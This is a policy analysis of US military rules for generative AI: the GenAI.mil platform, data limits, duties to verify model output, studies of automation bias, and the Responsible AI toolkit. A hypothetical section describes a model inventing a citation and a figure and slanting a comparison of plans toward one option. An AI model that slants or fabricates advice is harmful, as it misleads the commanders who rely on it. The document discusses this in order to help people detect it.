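By 2026 other teams were doing similar work. The CDAO had set up a GenAI.mil Task Force, which placed technical experts in the 82nd Airborne Division and XVIII Airborne Corps to build AI agents into their daily work. Collins (2026) reported in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* that, according to officials, this cut some tasks from days to minutes. A staff may still need hours to check a comparison that took minutes to produce.

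Elliott's move also suggests that the cell had become less distinct. GovConWire's *How DOW’s AI Rapid Capabilities Cell Is Accelerating GenAI for Military Missions* (March 2026) still named him as its director. His official biography calls him the "founding Director" and lists his new job as deputy chief for the CDAO's enterprise work. According to a CDAO leadership list, David Jin was filling that post on an acting basis by the middle of the year. At about that time, the cell's web page still described pilots as its priority.

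On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, after President Trump ordered the term "artificial intelligence" replaced across the government. Existing programmes would continue, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), but the announcement named only the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform. Vincent's *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) reports that the office's redesigned website lists just two officials and that Pentagon spokespeople would not provide an update on its structure. Outsiders can't tell whether the cell still exists as a separate team.

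## Approved platforms and the data allowed in them

The first authorised chatbots for military staffs were experiments. The Air Force had NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the department's main unclassified network. The Army had CamoGPT, and some users had a classified tool called SIPRGPT. A defence official quoted in DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* said these older tools drew on documents that users or their units had chosen, which suited work where accuracy mattered. But each service took its own approach, so two officers on the same joint staff could have different chatbots.

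GenAI.mil appeared on desktops across the department on 9 December 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent a memorandum the same day instructing the department to use it. In *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*, Arroyo (2025) reports that all service members, civilian employees and contractors could use the platform immediately for tasks such as research and writing documents, and could enter controlled unclassified information (CUI). Hegseth wanted AI "in your battle rhythm every single day". A battle rhythm is a headquarters' regular cycle of meetings and reports.

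Permission to enter controlled unclassified information (CUI) changed more for staffs than Hegseth's call to use the platform did. It gave them a department system on which the older CUI rules already allowed them to work, and it left in place the 2023 ban on putting CUI into public chatbots. Hegseth wrote that he "expected" people to use the platform, which is weaker than a command. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force told DefenseScoop that he did not feel forced to use it and would wait for specific instructions.

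### The models and the services that adopted them

At first, GenAI.mil offered only Gemini for Government, a version of Google's model. Google's newer Gemini 3.1 Pro followed in April 2026 (Nextgov, 2026, *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*). The department had announced in February that it would add ChatGPT, but it gave no date and did not address leakage or factual errors (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform*). ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government arrived on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Officials had also planned to add Anthropic's Claude, but a dispute over contract terms ended that plan.

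Security work explains much of the delay. Engineers had to build ChatGPT Mil in a separate environment because CUI "cannot be on a commercial model", a defence official said in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). A former official called the process "arduous". The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the department's networks, builds the environment, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker might get in or the model might get out. OpenAI promises in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that the data stays in the government environment and will not be used to train the company's public models.

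Lopez suggested in the department news service article *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* that three models would let users get "a first, second and third opinion". This could help a staff comparing courses of action, since disagreement between the models would show which points need closer checking. Agreement would be less informative, because the companies train their models on much of the same public text and the models can make the same mistake.

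Five of the six armed services had adopted GenAI.mil as their preferred platform by early February 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil*. The exception was the Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security and was developing a tool called Ask Hamilton. A Navy spokesperson called GenAI.mil the "mandated platform" for all users in the Department of the Navy. The Air Force was retiring NIPRGPT in favour of GenAI.mil, but the Army let its people keep using the models they already had.

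### What a Marine may enter

The Marine Corps set out its rules for generative AI in MARADMIN 018/26, a message to all Marines issued in January 2026. Marines must use government-issued equipment, so they cannot use a personal laptop even for a harmless question. GenAI.mil accepts typed questions and uploaded files, including PDF and Word documents, so a Marine preparing a brief can upload the staff's notes in full.

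The message approves the platform for CUI but not for personally identifiable information, protected health information or classified information. The exclusion of personal and health data is easy to overlook because the department's 2023 guidance treated both as kinds of CUI. Staff may enter a minesweeper's maintenance schedule marked CUI, for example, but not a crew list with medical notes. The restriction also affects some of the platform's most popular uses. Troops told DefenseScoop that they were using it for awards packages and performance reviews, and a Marine who follows the message literally must remove the name and other identifying details before asking for a draft.

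A file that contains even one secret paragraph cannot be uploaded to a platform approved only for unclassified data. Removing the paragraph may not be enough, because a collection of unclassified facts can be classified. Someone on the staff has to decide whether the remaining text is classified before uploading it.

The table below shows roughly which rules apply to each kind of information. The public chatbot column is based on the department's 2023 interim guidance, and the GenAI.mil column is based on the Marine Corps message.

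| Information | Public chatbot | GenAI.mil | Classified network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared for public release | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unclassified working notes that nobody has cleared | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| CUI without personal or health data | Barred | Allowed | Allowed if the system's approval covers it |
| Personal or health information | Barred | Barred | Depends on the system's approval |
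| Secret | Barred | Barred | Impact Level 6 or above |
| Above secret | Barred | Barred | Impact Level 7 |

Besides GenAI.mil, Marines may still use CamoGPT and other systems that meet the requirements for government networks, but only for each system's approved purpose. A command that wants to buy or build its own tool must first get approval from the Deputy Commandant for Information, who oversees generative AI for the Marine Corps. Users must verify the output of any tool and are responsible for the work they produce with it.

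The "web grounding" feature listed in the message complicates that check. It lets the model consult web pages while it composes an answer. At the launch, the Department of War presented this as a way to ensure reliable output and dramatically reduce hallucinations. The defence official who preferred the older tools called it "catastrophic for accuracy in any context", because Google's tool drew on stored web content by default and nobody had trained users to find the setting that turned it off. Both views have some merit. A model with a relevant page is less likely to invent a figure, but the page may be out of date or about something else. The four days for minesweepers in the major's table could have come from an article about another fleet. Google reportedly marks material from the web with citations, so the major could at least open the source.

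The rules cover data in much more detail than purpose. The Department of War lists planning among the unclassified work that ChatGPT Mil supports, but Pentagon and OpenAI officials, speaking on background, told Nextgov that they did not want models on GenAI.mil used for combat. This preference does not bind staff officers, and it leaves unclear whether a plan for an armed escort counts as planning or combat.

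### Classified networks

The department sorts cloud systems into Impact Levels by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. GenAI.mil is approved at Impact Level 5, the highest for unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret information, and Level 7 is a "semi-official term for the most highly classified systems", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). A real escort plan would probably be secret, in which case the major would need a model at Level 6 or above and a terminal on that model's network.

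Until 2026, a generative AI model on classified networks was likely to be Claude, which ran there as part of Palantir's tools for the Maven Smart System. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, later called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". In May the department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to put their technology on Level 6 and Level 7 networks. The Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies* limits the technology to "lawful operational use". Some companies were still settling details, and the department did not say when the technology would be available. Officials also planned to extend GenAI.mil to both levels, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026).

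*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Michael said in September that Maven was running ChatGPT and Grok, and that all its work had moved off Claude months earlier. He said about 90% of the department's classified AI work overall had moved, and he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok faster than either. Michael was a party to the dispute with Anthropic and offered no test results, so his remarks are weak evidence of which model compares plans best.

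The department does not appear to have published rules for users of these networks as specific as the Marine Corps message. It has also become harder to learn who is responsible for the networks. Vincent reported that in November Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was directing the Maven programme. Savan Kong, the department's former chief experience officer, objected that this "isn't a minor detail".

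### Using AI to decide what is classified

All these rules depend on information being labelled correctly. On 5 October 2026 Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a trial of AI to help with that work too. His memorandum, described in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (2026), calls for the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools developed by the Air Force, to be deployed on a small scale within six months. If the trial succeeds, ACME is to become the department's "single, digital authoritative reference" for original classification decisions, the first rulings that a given kind of information is secret. Specially designated officials have historically made those rulings, and staff officers rely on them when they mark their own papers.

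The case for trying it is strong. An Air Force notice to industry in August said that hundreds of officials were working with outdated programs, that over-classification was frequent, and that there was a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. Over-classification can prevent staffs from sharing useful facts with allies and from entering harmless notes into GenAI.mil.

The opposite mistake would be worse. If ACME marked a secret sailing date as unclassified, the major and anyone else who relied on that ruling could put the date into GenAI.mil in good faith. Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought automation could reduce mislabelling but warned that it might also spread errors faster. He also raised the problem of aggregation. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models the trial would use.

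### What remains of the 2023 limits

The ban on putting controlled unclassified information (CUI) or classified information into a public chatbot still applies in full. For Marines, the exclusion of personal and health data now also covers an approved platform. Anything typed into a public chatbot still seems to need clearance for release, though this requirement matters less now that staffs can put their notes elsewhere.

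The Space Force's pause has ended, and the Navy has effectively reversed its advice against operational use. AFCEA reports that in a spring 2026 memorandum the Navy asks people to measure the time AI saves them and announces a challenge to recognise those with "the greatest measurable time savings". A major who spent an hour checking a comparison of plans would be at a disadvantage in this challenge, unless the organisers subtracted checking time from everyone's savings.

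Some supervisors have gone further than the Navy. One official told Vincent in September that staff could not bring in a product unless they had "run it through AI at least once". Officers on that team can no longer avoid language models altogether, as a careful officer might have done in 2023.

### Users and their questions

Most official figures count everyone who has ever used GenAI.mil. By 31 August 2026, that total was more than 1.7 million people, according to the Grok launch announcement cited by MeriTalk. Graham (2026) reports in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that a senior official gave that weekly figure in September. A weekly count should not exceed the number of people who have ever logged on, so either several hundred thousand people joined within about three weeks of ChatGPT's arrival or officials had changed their counting method.

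Neither number is a count of daily users. In June Michael said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day", according to DefenseScoop (2026), but later that month the Department of War put the number who had ever used GenAI.mil at just over 1.6 million. Both can be right only if nearly everyone who had tried the platform was using it daily, which is hard to believe. The totals also don't measure quality, and Fortune (2026) wrote that it was still unclear whether the resulting work was any good.

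The first users of GenAI.mil disagreed about how useful it was. An infantry corporal told DefenseScoop in December 2025 that the platform had helped him write entire standard operating procedures, including points he would not have thought of, though he insisted on checking its output. A senior Army official considered Gemini one of the best models the department had supplied. A reservist found its 60-day training plans acceptable but generic, with too few doctrinal terms. Others complained that GenAI.mil could do less than NIPRGPT, which it was replacing.

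Some of those complaints persisted into September 2026, when an official told Vincent that 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home accomplished as much as four hours on government systems. On those systems, the official could not build agents, which are programs that carry out a series of tasks for a user. The department had by then counted hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil. The official and the department probably meant different things by "agents", since the official wanted software that could work inside an email inbox. The official's account of working at home also lends some support to Nicolas Chaillan's warning about personal accounts.

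Troops had more trouble finding out what they were allowed to do. DefenseScoop found that at launch the Pentagon had banned uploading personal data but had issued no comprehensive guide or formal training for the platform. The department has since offered free training on each model. Several people wanted to know who could see their prompts and how long the system kept them. Others asked whether a unit could use the platform for particular jobs, such as the risk assessment worksheet for a rifle range or a weather analysis before a drone flight. They also asked who would be to blame if the model made a mistake in one of these, nobody caught it, and someone died. The Pentagon office responsible for GenAI.mil did not answer DefenseScoop's detailed questions before publication.

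## The duty to check what a model writes

Before GenAI.mil opened, the Army and the Marine Corps had partly answered the troops' question about blame by making whoever uses a model to prepare a paper responsible for it. The rules on how to check the paper first are less detailed. Most of them come from five documents, and only the one on public affairs sets out a procedure.

### What each document requires

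Jane Rathbun's Navy memorandum of September 2023, better known for its limits on data, also required a thorough human review to counter hallucinations, according to Federal News Network. Users should also proofread and fact-check their inputs and the model's outputs, judge whether the sources were credible, and address inaccuracies and possible intellectual property problems. None of the later service documents contains as full a list of checks. Press accounts of the memo mention no duty to disclose the use of a model.

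Rathbun had made leaders accountable for errors, but the Army put the burden of checking on individual users. In the U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024), Leonel Garciga, the chief information officer, wrote that users "should distrust and verify all outputs prior to use", but he did not explain how. In the background section, he wrote that the tools must have "a robust review process" that "may include" human critical thinking, so on a literal reading another program could do the reviewing.

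Garciga also said that users are "not inherently responsible" for what a tool generates, but are responsible for the products and decisions they make with its help. The major preparing the brief on the strait would be at fault for passing on the four-day figure for the minesweepers, but not for the model's having invented it. Garciga added that users should label any document that a model wrote in whole or in part, and should use their judgment about whether to add a citation. He didn't explain how a citation differs from a label, so a soldier could read the guidance on citations as making labels optional.

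The Marine Corps guidance, NAVMC 5239.1, issued in December 2024, copied much of Garciga's text, including the sentence about distrust, but tightened two points. Marines are "responsible for labeling" documents that a model helped to create, whereas soldiers only "should" label them. The Marine Corps also left out the assurance that users are not inherently responsible for output, and made them responsible for it once they accept it. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the guidance "mandates" checking, although the sentence it quoted uses "should". A Marine could easily read the guidance as a requirement too, but the only harm would be the time spent checking.

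MARADMIN 018/26, the January 2026 message about GenAI.mil, makes all personnel responsible for "critically evaluating and verifying any output" before official use. The Marine Corps also warned in the message that output may be incomplete, while the earlier Army and Marine guidance warned only of invented, misleading or biased content. Captain Lugo of Task Force Lima had worried about omissions. The message has no labelling clause, but it refers Marines to the announcement of the 2024 guidance, so the duty to label presumably continues.

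Public affairs offices have much more specific duties under the Department of Defense's *Public Affairs Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an instruction that took effect that July. Before an office uses a model to write something for the public, it must test the tool and prepare a plan that states who will review the output. The reviewers may check whether the text attributes statements to the right people, whether its sources are generally considered authoritative, and whether newer sources have shown it to be wrong or out of date. An office can adapt these checks to the product, but it can't release text that nobody can verify.

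Parnell also required offices to disclose their use of a model if it created content central to the product, if readers might otherwise misunderstand, or if the text carries someone's byline. If the model only improved the wording, disclosure is usually recommended but not required. The notice must describe what the model did and confirm that staff reviewed the result. Public affairs staff must also be able to identify the machine-written parts if asked.

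| Document | Who checks | What they look for | Disclosure | Who answers for errors | Wording on checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navy memorandum, September 2023 | Users, as part of a human review | False data, weak sources, intellectual property problems | Press accounts mention none | Leaders of the organisation | "Must" for the review and "should" for users' own checks, as the press reported them |
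| Army guidance, June 2024 | Users | Invented or biased content | Users "should" label | The user, for products and decisions | "Should" |
| NAVMC 5239.1, December 2024 | Users | Inaccurate, misleading, false or biased content | Users are "responsible for" labelling | The user | "Should" |
| MARADMIN 018/26, January 2026 | All personnel who use GenAI.mil | Inaccurate, biased or incomplete content | No clause of its own | The user | "Are responsible for" |
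| Public affairs instruction, July 2025 | Reviewers whom the office chooses in advance | Attribution, authority of sources, newer evidence | Notice required for central content | The personnel who use the tool | "Will" and "must" |

Parnell's instruction covers only public affairs work. If the commander decides to escort the merchant ships and a press officer has a model write the announcement, the press officer needs a reviewer and must tell readers that a model wrote it. The major who had a model compare the plans has only the looser service guidance to follow. Parnell's stated concern was public trust in official information, and there appears to be no equivalent instruction to protect a commander's trust in the staff.

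### Which rules apply in December 2026

Garciga's guidance stays in force until the Army supersedes it, rescinds it or writes it into a regulation, and no replacement appears to have come out. He later used firmer language, but about records, in the U.S. Army's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance with Records Management, Privacy Protection, and Freedom of Information* (2025). It told the owners of AI systems that they must capture prompts and outputs, decide which ones count as official records, and keep those records. The public can request them under freedom of information law. In August 2026 the National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) addressed the same subject for all federal agencies.

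Keeping records would help an investigator afterwards, although it does not oblige anyone to check accuracy. If the minesweepers took nine days to arrive, the stored conversation would show that the staff's notes contained no figure and that the model had added one. An officer who knows the conversation will be kept also has a reason to read the answer carefully.

Both Marine Corps documents still apply, and the president of Marine Corps University relied on them in June 2026 when he set a stricter rule for his command. Under that rule, *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), staff "must verify all AI-generated content" against doctrine and policy, and AI must never be the "sole source" of truth behind an administrative decision. Students may use models for most work, but they must cite any text they borrow, disclose how they used the model, and do the underlying analysis themselves.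 A major who submitted the model's ranking of the three plans as coursework without disclosing its origin would be committing plagiarism, but no rule this clear covers the same major's work in a headquarters.

The Air Force does not appear to have issued a service-wide checking rule like the Army's. Its Doctrine Note 25-1 discusses how people and machines should work together. ExecutiveGov describes the note as a bridge between existing policies and future operational needs, so it is closer to advice than to an order. The Navy memorandum's standing remains doubtful.

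Public affairs is still the busiest area for new guidance. In the summer of 2026 the National Guard Bureau wrote a memorandum on AI to supplement the department's instruction. Major Meg Wood, who leads the bureau's public affairs policy branch, told Sergeant First Class Amber Peck that Guard offices would receive it "to consider for incorporating" into their own procedures. In the same interview she described policy as standards "we all have to uphold", so it is unclear whether Guard offices must adopt the memorandum or only consider it.

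These documents may not cover officers on joint staffs. Garciga addressed his guidance to Army headquarters and commands, the Army Reserve and the Army National Guard. He did not include the combatant commands, which draw their people from every service and would probably run an operation in the strait. An Army major in one of them could reasonably ask whether the guidance applies there. The CDAO's July 2024 memorandum for the whole department probably covers these officers, but the department does not publish it. According to a footnote in the public affairs instruction, authorised personnel must request a copy in writing.

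### A false citation and a slanted comparison

Suppose the major's table also cites a Navy study of minesweeping that does not exist and treats the three plans unevenly. It gives the escort's sailing time in good weather with every ship available, but the time for the route around the strait in bad weather with crowded ports. It calls the likely losses among the escorts "manageable" and the carrier group "provocative". The staff's notes contain some support for each of these times and descriptions, but a commander who saw only the table would think the escort was by far the best plan.

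The major can find the false citation in a few minutes by searching for the study. Every version of the duty covers this search. Rathbun told users to check the credibility of sources, and "verify all outputs" must at least mean looking up a reference. A citation to a real study that does not support the claim would take longer to catch, because the major would have to open the study and read the relevant pages.

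The slant is much harder to find, because no document contains the correct ranking for the major to compare it with. Each entry passes when the major checks it against the notes. The Army and the Marine Corps warn of biased results, and both want systems that let users accept or reject the output. That choice works better for a single figure than for a table whose fault lies in which true facts the model selected.

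To find the slant, the major would have to redo part of the comparison. The major could write down the assumptions about weather, ports and available ships and apply the same ones to each plan, or give the notes to a colleague who has not seen the table and ask for the best case for going around the strait. The major could also list the plans in a different order and run the request again. If the recommendation changed, it would depend on something other than the merits of the plans, but an unchanged recommendation could still be slanted.

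None of the service documents requires any of this. A soldier who removed the false citation, corrected the minesweeper figure and passed on the slanted table would probably have done everything Garciga asked. A Marine must do slightly more, because the January 2026 message calls for critical evaluation as well as verification. However, the message gives no test for whether an evaluation was critical enough.

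Disclosure could help here if it showed the commander which part of the brief to question. A label stating only that the staff used AI would prompt some questions, but fewer once most slides carried one, which is likely in offices where supervisors want every product to go through a model. *Disclosing and Citing Generative Artificial Intelligence in Air Force Writing*, an article from Air University, argues that the Air Force should require a disclosure statement. It describes the Naval Postgraduate School's format, in which writers name the tool and explain why and how they used it. In the major's case, such a statement might read that a model drafted the table, that the major corrected the minesweeper figure, and that nobody had tested the ranking.

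### How well people catch machine errors

All these duties assume that a person who looks at a machine's answer will notice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is better than their own judgment.

Trusting automated systems too much and wrongly rejecting their output have both contributed to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries, and a practice of defaulting to the automated settings, helped cause two accidents that killed three people. According to Lauren Kahn and her colleagues, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it.

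Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each one belonged to their own military or to an adversary. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which they saw only part of the aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most test rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right, and varied whether they told participants that the adviser had been tested extensively or was still in training.

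Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the researchers' model predicted a change 20% of the time for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for people in the middle, and 16% for people with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People who had failed every practice round changed their answers on AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect practice scores.

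The curve measures reliance rather than error, because the advice was right half the time and a changed answer was not necessarily a mistake. It also compares different people at one moment, so it doesn't prove that teaching someone a little about AI would make that person more trusting. Still, it is a reason for caution about short courses. The Marine Corps' compulsory AI course takes roughly 45 minutes online and stresses awareness and practical use over technical expertise, according to Task & Purpose (2026). A Marine who had never used a model might learn just enough from the course to start relying on one.

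Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, later tested future officers. In May 2025 they gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had also attended university and were 25 or younger. To measure automation bias, they used only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which a careful person could see enough of the aircraft to identify it. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of these rounds, and the civilians in 9.0%.

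Both percentages understate how often wrong advice misled people, because the researchers also counted rounds in which the AI was right. When they analysed only the rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates were 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the civilians. The cadets still did much better, but wrong advice changed their minds about one time in twelve, even though the evidence was in front of them.

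Kahn and colleagues also reported that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of the rounds. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of rounds in the analysis is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, which suggests that the researchers counted people who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it.

Even a reviewer who misses only one mistake in twelve has a sizable chance of missing at least one in a whole brief. If the model's comparison contains five separate mistakes and a reviewer has an independent 8.3% chance of missing each, the cadets' rate, the chance that at least one reaches the commander is 1 − (1 − 0.083)⁵, or about 35%. At the civilians' rate of 18.2%, it is about 63%. A second reviewer as good as the cadets, working independently, would cut the 35% to about 3%, but may check less carefully after seeing that a colleague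 has approved the table. These estimates use error rates from aircraft recognition, and the rates for staff papers could be quite different.

### Whether training and time make review work

The cadets' results are the best evidence in these studies that trained people can review a machine's advice well. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and about making high-stakes decisions. The cadets were enthusiastic about AI but more worried than the civilians about its dangers, and on balance they did not believe it was more accurate than people. They also paid attention to evidence of quality, roughly as a staff officer should when using a model. They switched nearly twice as often when they heard that an adviser had been extensively tested, while the young civilians made almost no distinction.

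Horowitz and Kahn's survey gives the case some further support. Among participants who had done badly during practice, those with more background in AI made better use of the advice. The share of their changes that corrected a wrong answer rose from around 50% to nearly 70% as background increased. The effect of time is less clear. People switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but in those rounds the researchers hid more of the aircraft as well as limiting time, so the result isn't evidence of what an extra hour would do for the major.

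It is also uncertain whether training explains the cadets' advantage. They scored 77% in practice against the civilians' 52%, and they knew more about AI. Yet the cadets' advantage remained when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for both differences, and neither practice scores nor background in AI predicted who would follow wrong advice. If knowledge of AI had protected the cadets, background in AI probably would have predicted this. Selection for West Point, military training in general or the three years between the two surveys may account for some of the gap. Fewer than half of the cadets contacted completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious than the rest. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

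Staff work is also harder to review than the aircraft task. The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, which gave people reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varies. As the models on GenAI.mil improve, an officer may go weeks without finding a mistake and stop looking for one. Total errors could still fall, but the officer would be more likely to miss those that remained.

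Participants also had to give their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas the major who asked the model for a recommendation may never have formed one independently. The experiment could not measure omissions, because nobody had the chance to correct something the adviser had failed to mention. Neither study involved text. A person can check a wing against a reference picture in seconds, but a reviewer has no similar reference for judging whether a paper compares three plans fairly. These differences all suggest that people reviewing staff papers will miss more than the cadets did.

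According to Kahn and colleagues, research on automation bias finds that the most effective measures against it make people engage critically with an output and verify it independently. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. If the major asks the model to justify its ranking, a fluent paragraph on why the escort is best might therefore make the major less likely to question the table.

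The experiment's procedure would be a better safeguard. The major has five hours before the brief and could spend the first twenty minutes ranking the three plans from the notes, with a line of reasons for each, before using the model. If the model's ranking then differed, the major would have a specific disagreement to investigate, and if it matched, the commander would still have one judgment that a person had reached without the model. The service documents do not require this, but a commander can, and an order to write down a ranking first is much easier to enforce than advice to "distrust and verify".

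## The Responsible AI principles and toolkit

Besides requiring checks on what a model writes, the department has tried to influence earlier decisions about whether to build or buy a tool and how to test it. It has done this through Responsible AI, a term that covers five ethical principles and the processes for applying them. The department adopted the principles in February 2020, nearly three years before ChatGPT appeared, and they apply to all its AI, including weapons. Courtney (2026) notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that officials based them on the law of war, the Constitution and Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces.

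### The five principles

The Department of Defense's *A Closer Look* sets out the principles in general terms. For a tool that drafts staff advice, they would mean roughly the following:

- Responsible. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI. For the major preparing the brief on the strait, this amounts to much the same as the service rules on checking.
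- Equitable. The department will take deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias. Most discussion of bias in AI concerns unfairness to groups of people, but the wording is broad enough to include a model that favours whichever plan comes first on the list.
- Traceable. The relevant personnel must understand the technology well enough, with the help of methods, data sources and documents that they can audit. A staff should be able to trace the four days for the minesweepers to a source. With a commercial language model, even the developer usually can't say which training text produced a particular figure.
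- Reliable. Each AI capability must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within them. A model tested on summarising reports would need separate tests before a staff used it to rank plans.
- Governable. People must be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch off a system that shows it. Switching off a chatbot is easy, but this does not remove its advice from a brief that the commander has already read.

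GenAI.mil fits the fourth principle poorly because users can type anything into a general-purpose chatbot, so it has no short list of uses to test one by one. Task Force Lima's acceptability criteria would have helped, but the task force never published them.

Only the first principle applies directly to individual personnel. The other four are commitments about the department's systems. An officer can do little about them beyond choosing a suitable tool, since reading a model's answer carefully, for example, does not make the model traceable.

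### From principles to a process

In May 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, ordered officials to put the principles into practice. A working council produced a plan in June 2022. *Pentagon Launches Strategy for Responsible AI Implementation* (Edwards, 2022) lists the plan's six themes: governance, warfighter trust, the product and acquisition life cycle, requirements validation, a wider "ecosystem" for responsible AI, and the workforce. The department set itself 64 lines of effort under these themes.

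The Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway* (2022) said the plan would reduce "uncertainty and hesitancy" and let the department move faster. Hicks wanted teams to consider the principles throughout a project and, as Courtney recounts, rejected the idea that an ethical review before purchase or a final check before fielding would be enough. This approach is sensible for software that changes every few months, but it left no single point at which a reviewer could refuse a tool.

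The CDAO released the Responsible AI Toolkit in November 2023. CDAO's *RAI Toolkit Executive Summary* calls it the cornerstone of the 2022 plan and describes the first version as a "minimum viable product". The developers drew on earlier guidelines from the Defense Innovation Unit, a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and an engineering standard for ethical concerns in system design. They began with the governance of technology and left "operational guidance" for later versions. The first version would therefore have helped engineers building a tool more than staff officers trying to use a finished one responsibly.

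The CDAO also had foreign audiences in mind. Matthew Johnson, its Responsible AI director, saw the toolkit as a way to promote American values on AI and contrast them with China's approach, according to Breaking Defense. The office published the toolkit online and developed a version with NATO.

### A planning tool goes through the assessment

Suppose a project manager at a combatant command uses the toolkit to plan the command's own software for comparing courses of action. According to the CDAO's instructions, the manager can open the web form without creating an account. The manager can filter the questions by job, ethical principle or technical discipline, or use the "Gate" setting to see only the most critical items. Each item also lists who should be responsible, accountable, supporting, consulted or informed, so the manager can see who should help with a question about statistical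 testing, for example.

The form covers a project from first idea to use through six activities, whose initials spell SHIELD: set foundations, hone operationalisations, improve and innovate, evaluate status, log for traceability, and detect through continuous monitoring.

The early questions in CDAO's *SHIELD Ideation* deal with requirements. The team must describe what it needs in operational terms, including all the situations it expects, and then translate those needs into functions and technical specifications. Here, the operational requirement might be to compare up to five plans overnight from a staff's notes, even when the notes contradict each other. One function might be to link every number to the note it came from, and the matching specification would cap the share of numbers with no source.

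The team then looks for risks, using the companion DoD AI Guide on Risk (DAGR). The questions in CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* include how the team has tested whether error rates stay consistent in real-world settings, whether it has considered effects on allies, and how often it will repeat the analysis. The team must also describe its discussions with the official who can grant an authority to operate.

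The team records its findings as Statements of Concern, short factual statements that it revisits as the project develops. For the planning tool, one might read, "The software may give a sailing time that does not appear in the staff's notes." Another might be that the software describes one plan's losses as manageable and a similar plan's losses as severe. A statement can also record an opportunity, such as finding contradictions between notes that a tired planner would miss.

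In the next stage, the team must decide how to measure each problem. The questions in CDAO's *SHIELD Assessment* cover whether every requirement, concern and countermeasure has a method of assessment and "benchmarks of success and failure". This is probably the most useful part of the toolkit for staff advice, because it would make someone write down an acceptable error rate before a commander relied on the software. But the team chooses the benchmark, so it could answer the question by accepting either one unsupported number in a thousand or one in ten.

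The form links to more than 70 tools for reducing risks or improving a system. Most are open-source products from industry. The CDAO does not endorse these products, and teams must get them approved in the normal way before installing them.

Before deployment, the team answers questions about trials in working conditions and on the hardware the staff will use. CDAO's *SHIELD Integration & Deployment* also covers whether users understand the system's limits and errors, whether their training worked, and whether they have somewhere to report concerns. After deployment, the team is supposed to keep monitoring the tool and updating its Statements of Concern.

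At the end, the manager can export the answers as a PDF or as a data file that a colleague can load into the form. The web app does not save a copy, so the CDAO will not have one unless somebody sends it. The export contains the team's own description of its work, without a grade. It might help an official decide whether to grant an authority to operate, but it does not replace that approval.

### The version for generative AI

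On 11 December 2024, the day Radha Plumb closed Task Force Lima, the CDAO published a separate version of the toolkit for generative AI. It was meant to help project leaders apply the Guidelines and Guardrails memorandum of July 2024. Plumb described the work as "translating our rules into a tool kit", according to the CDAO.

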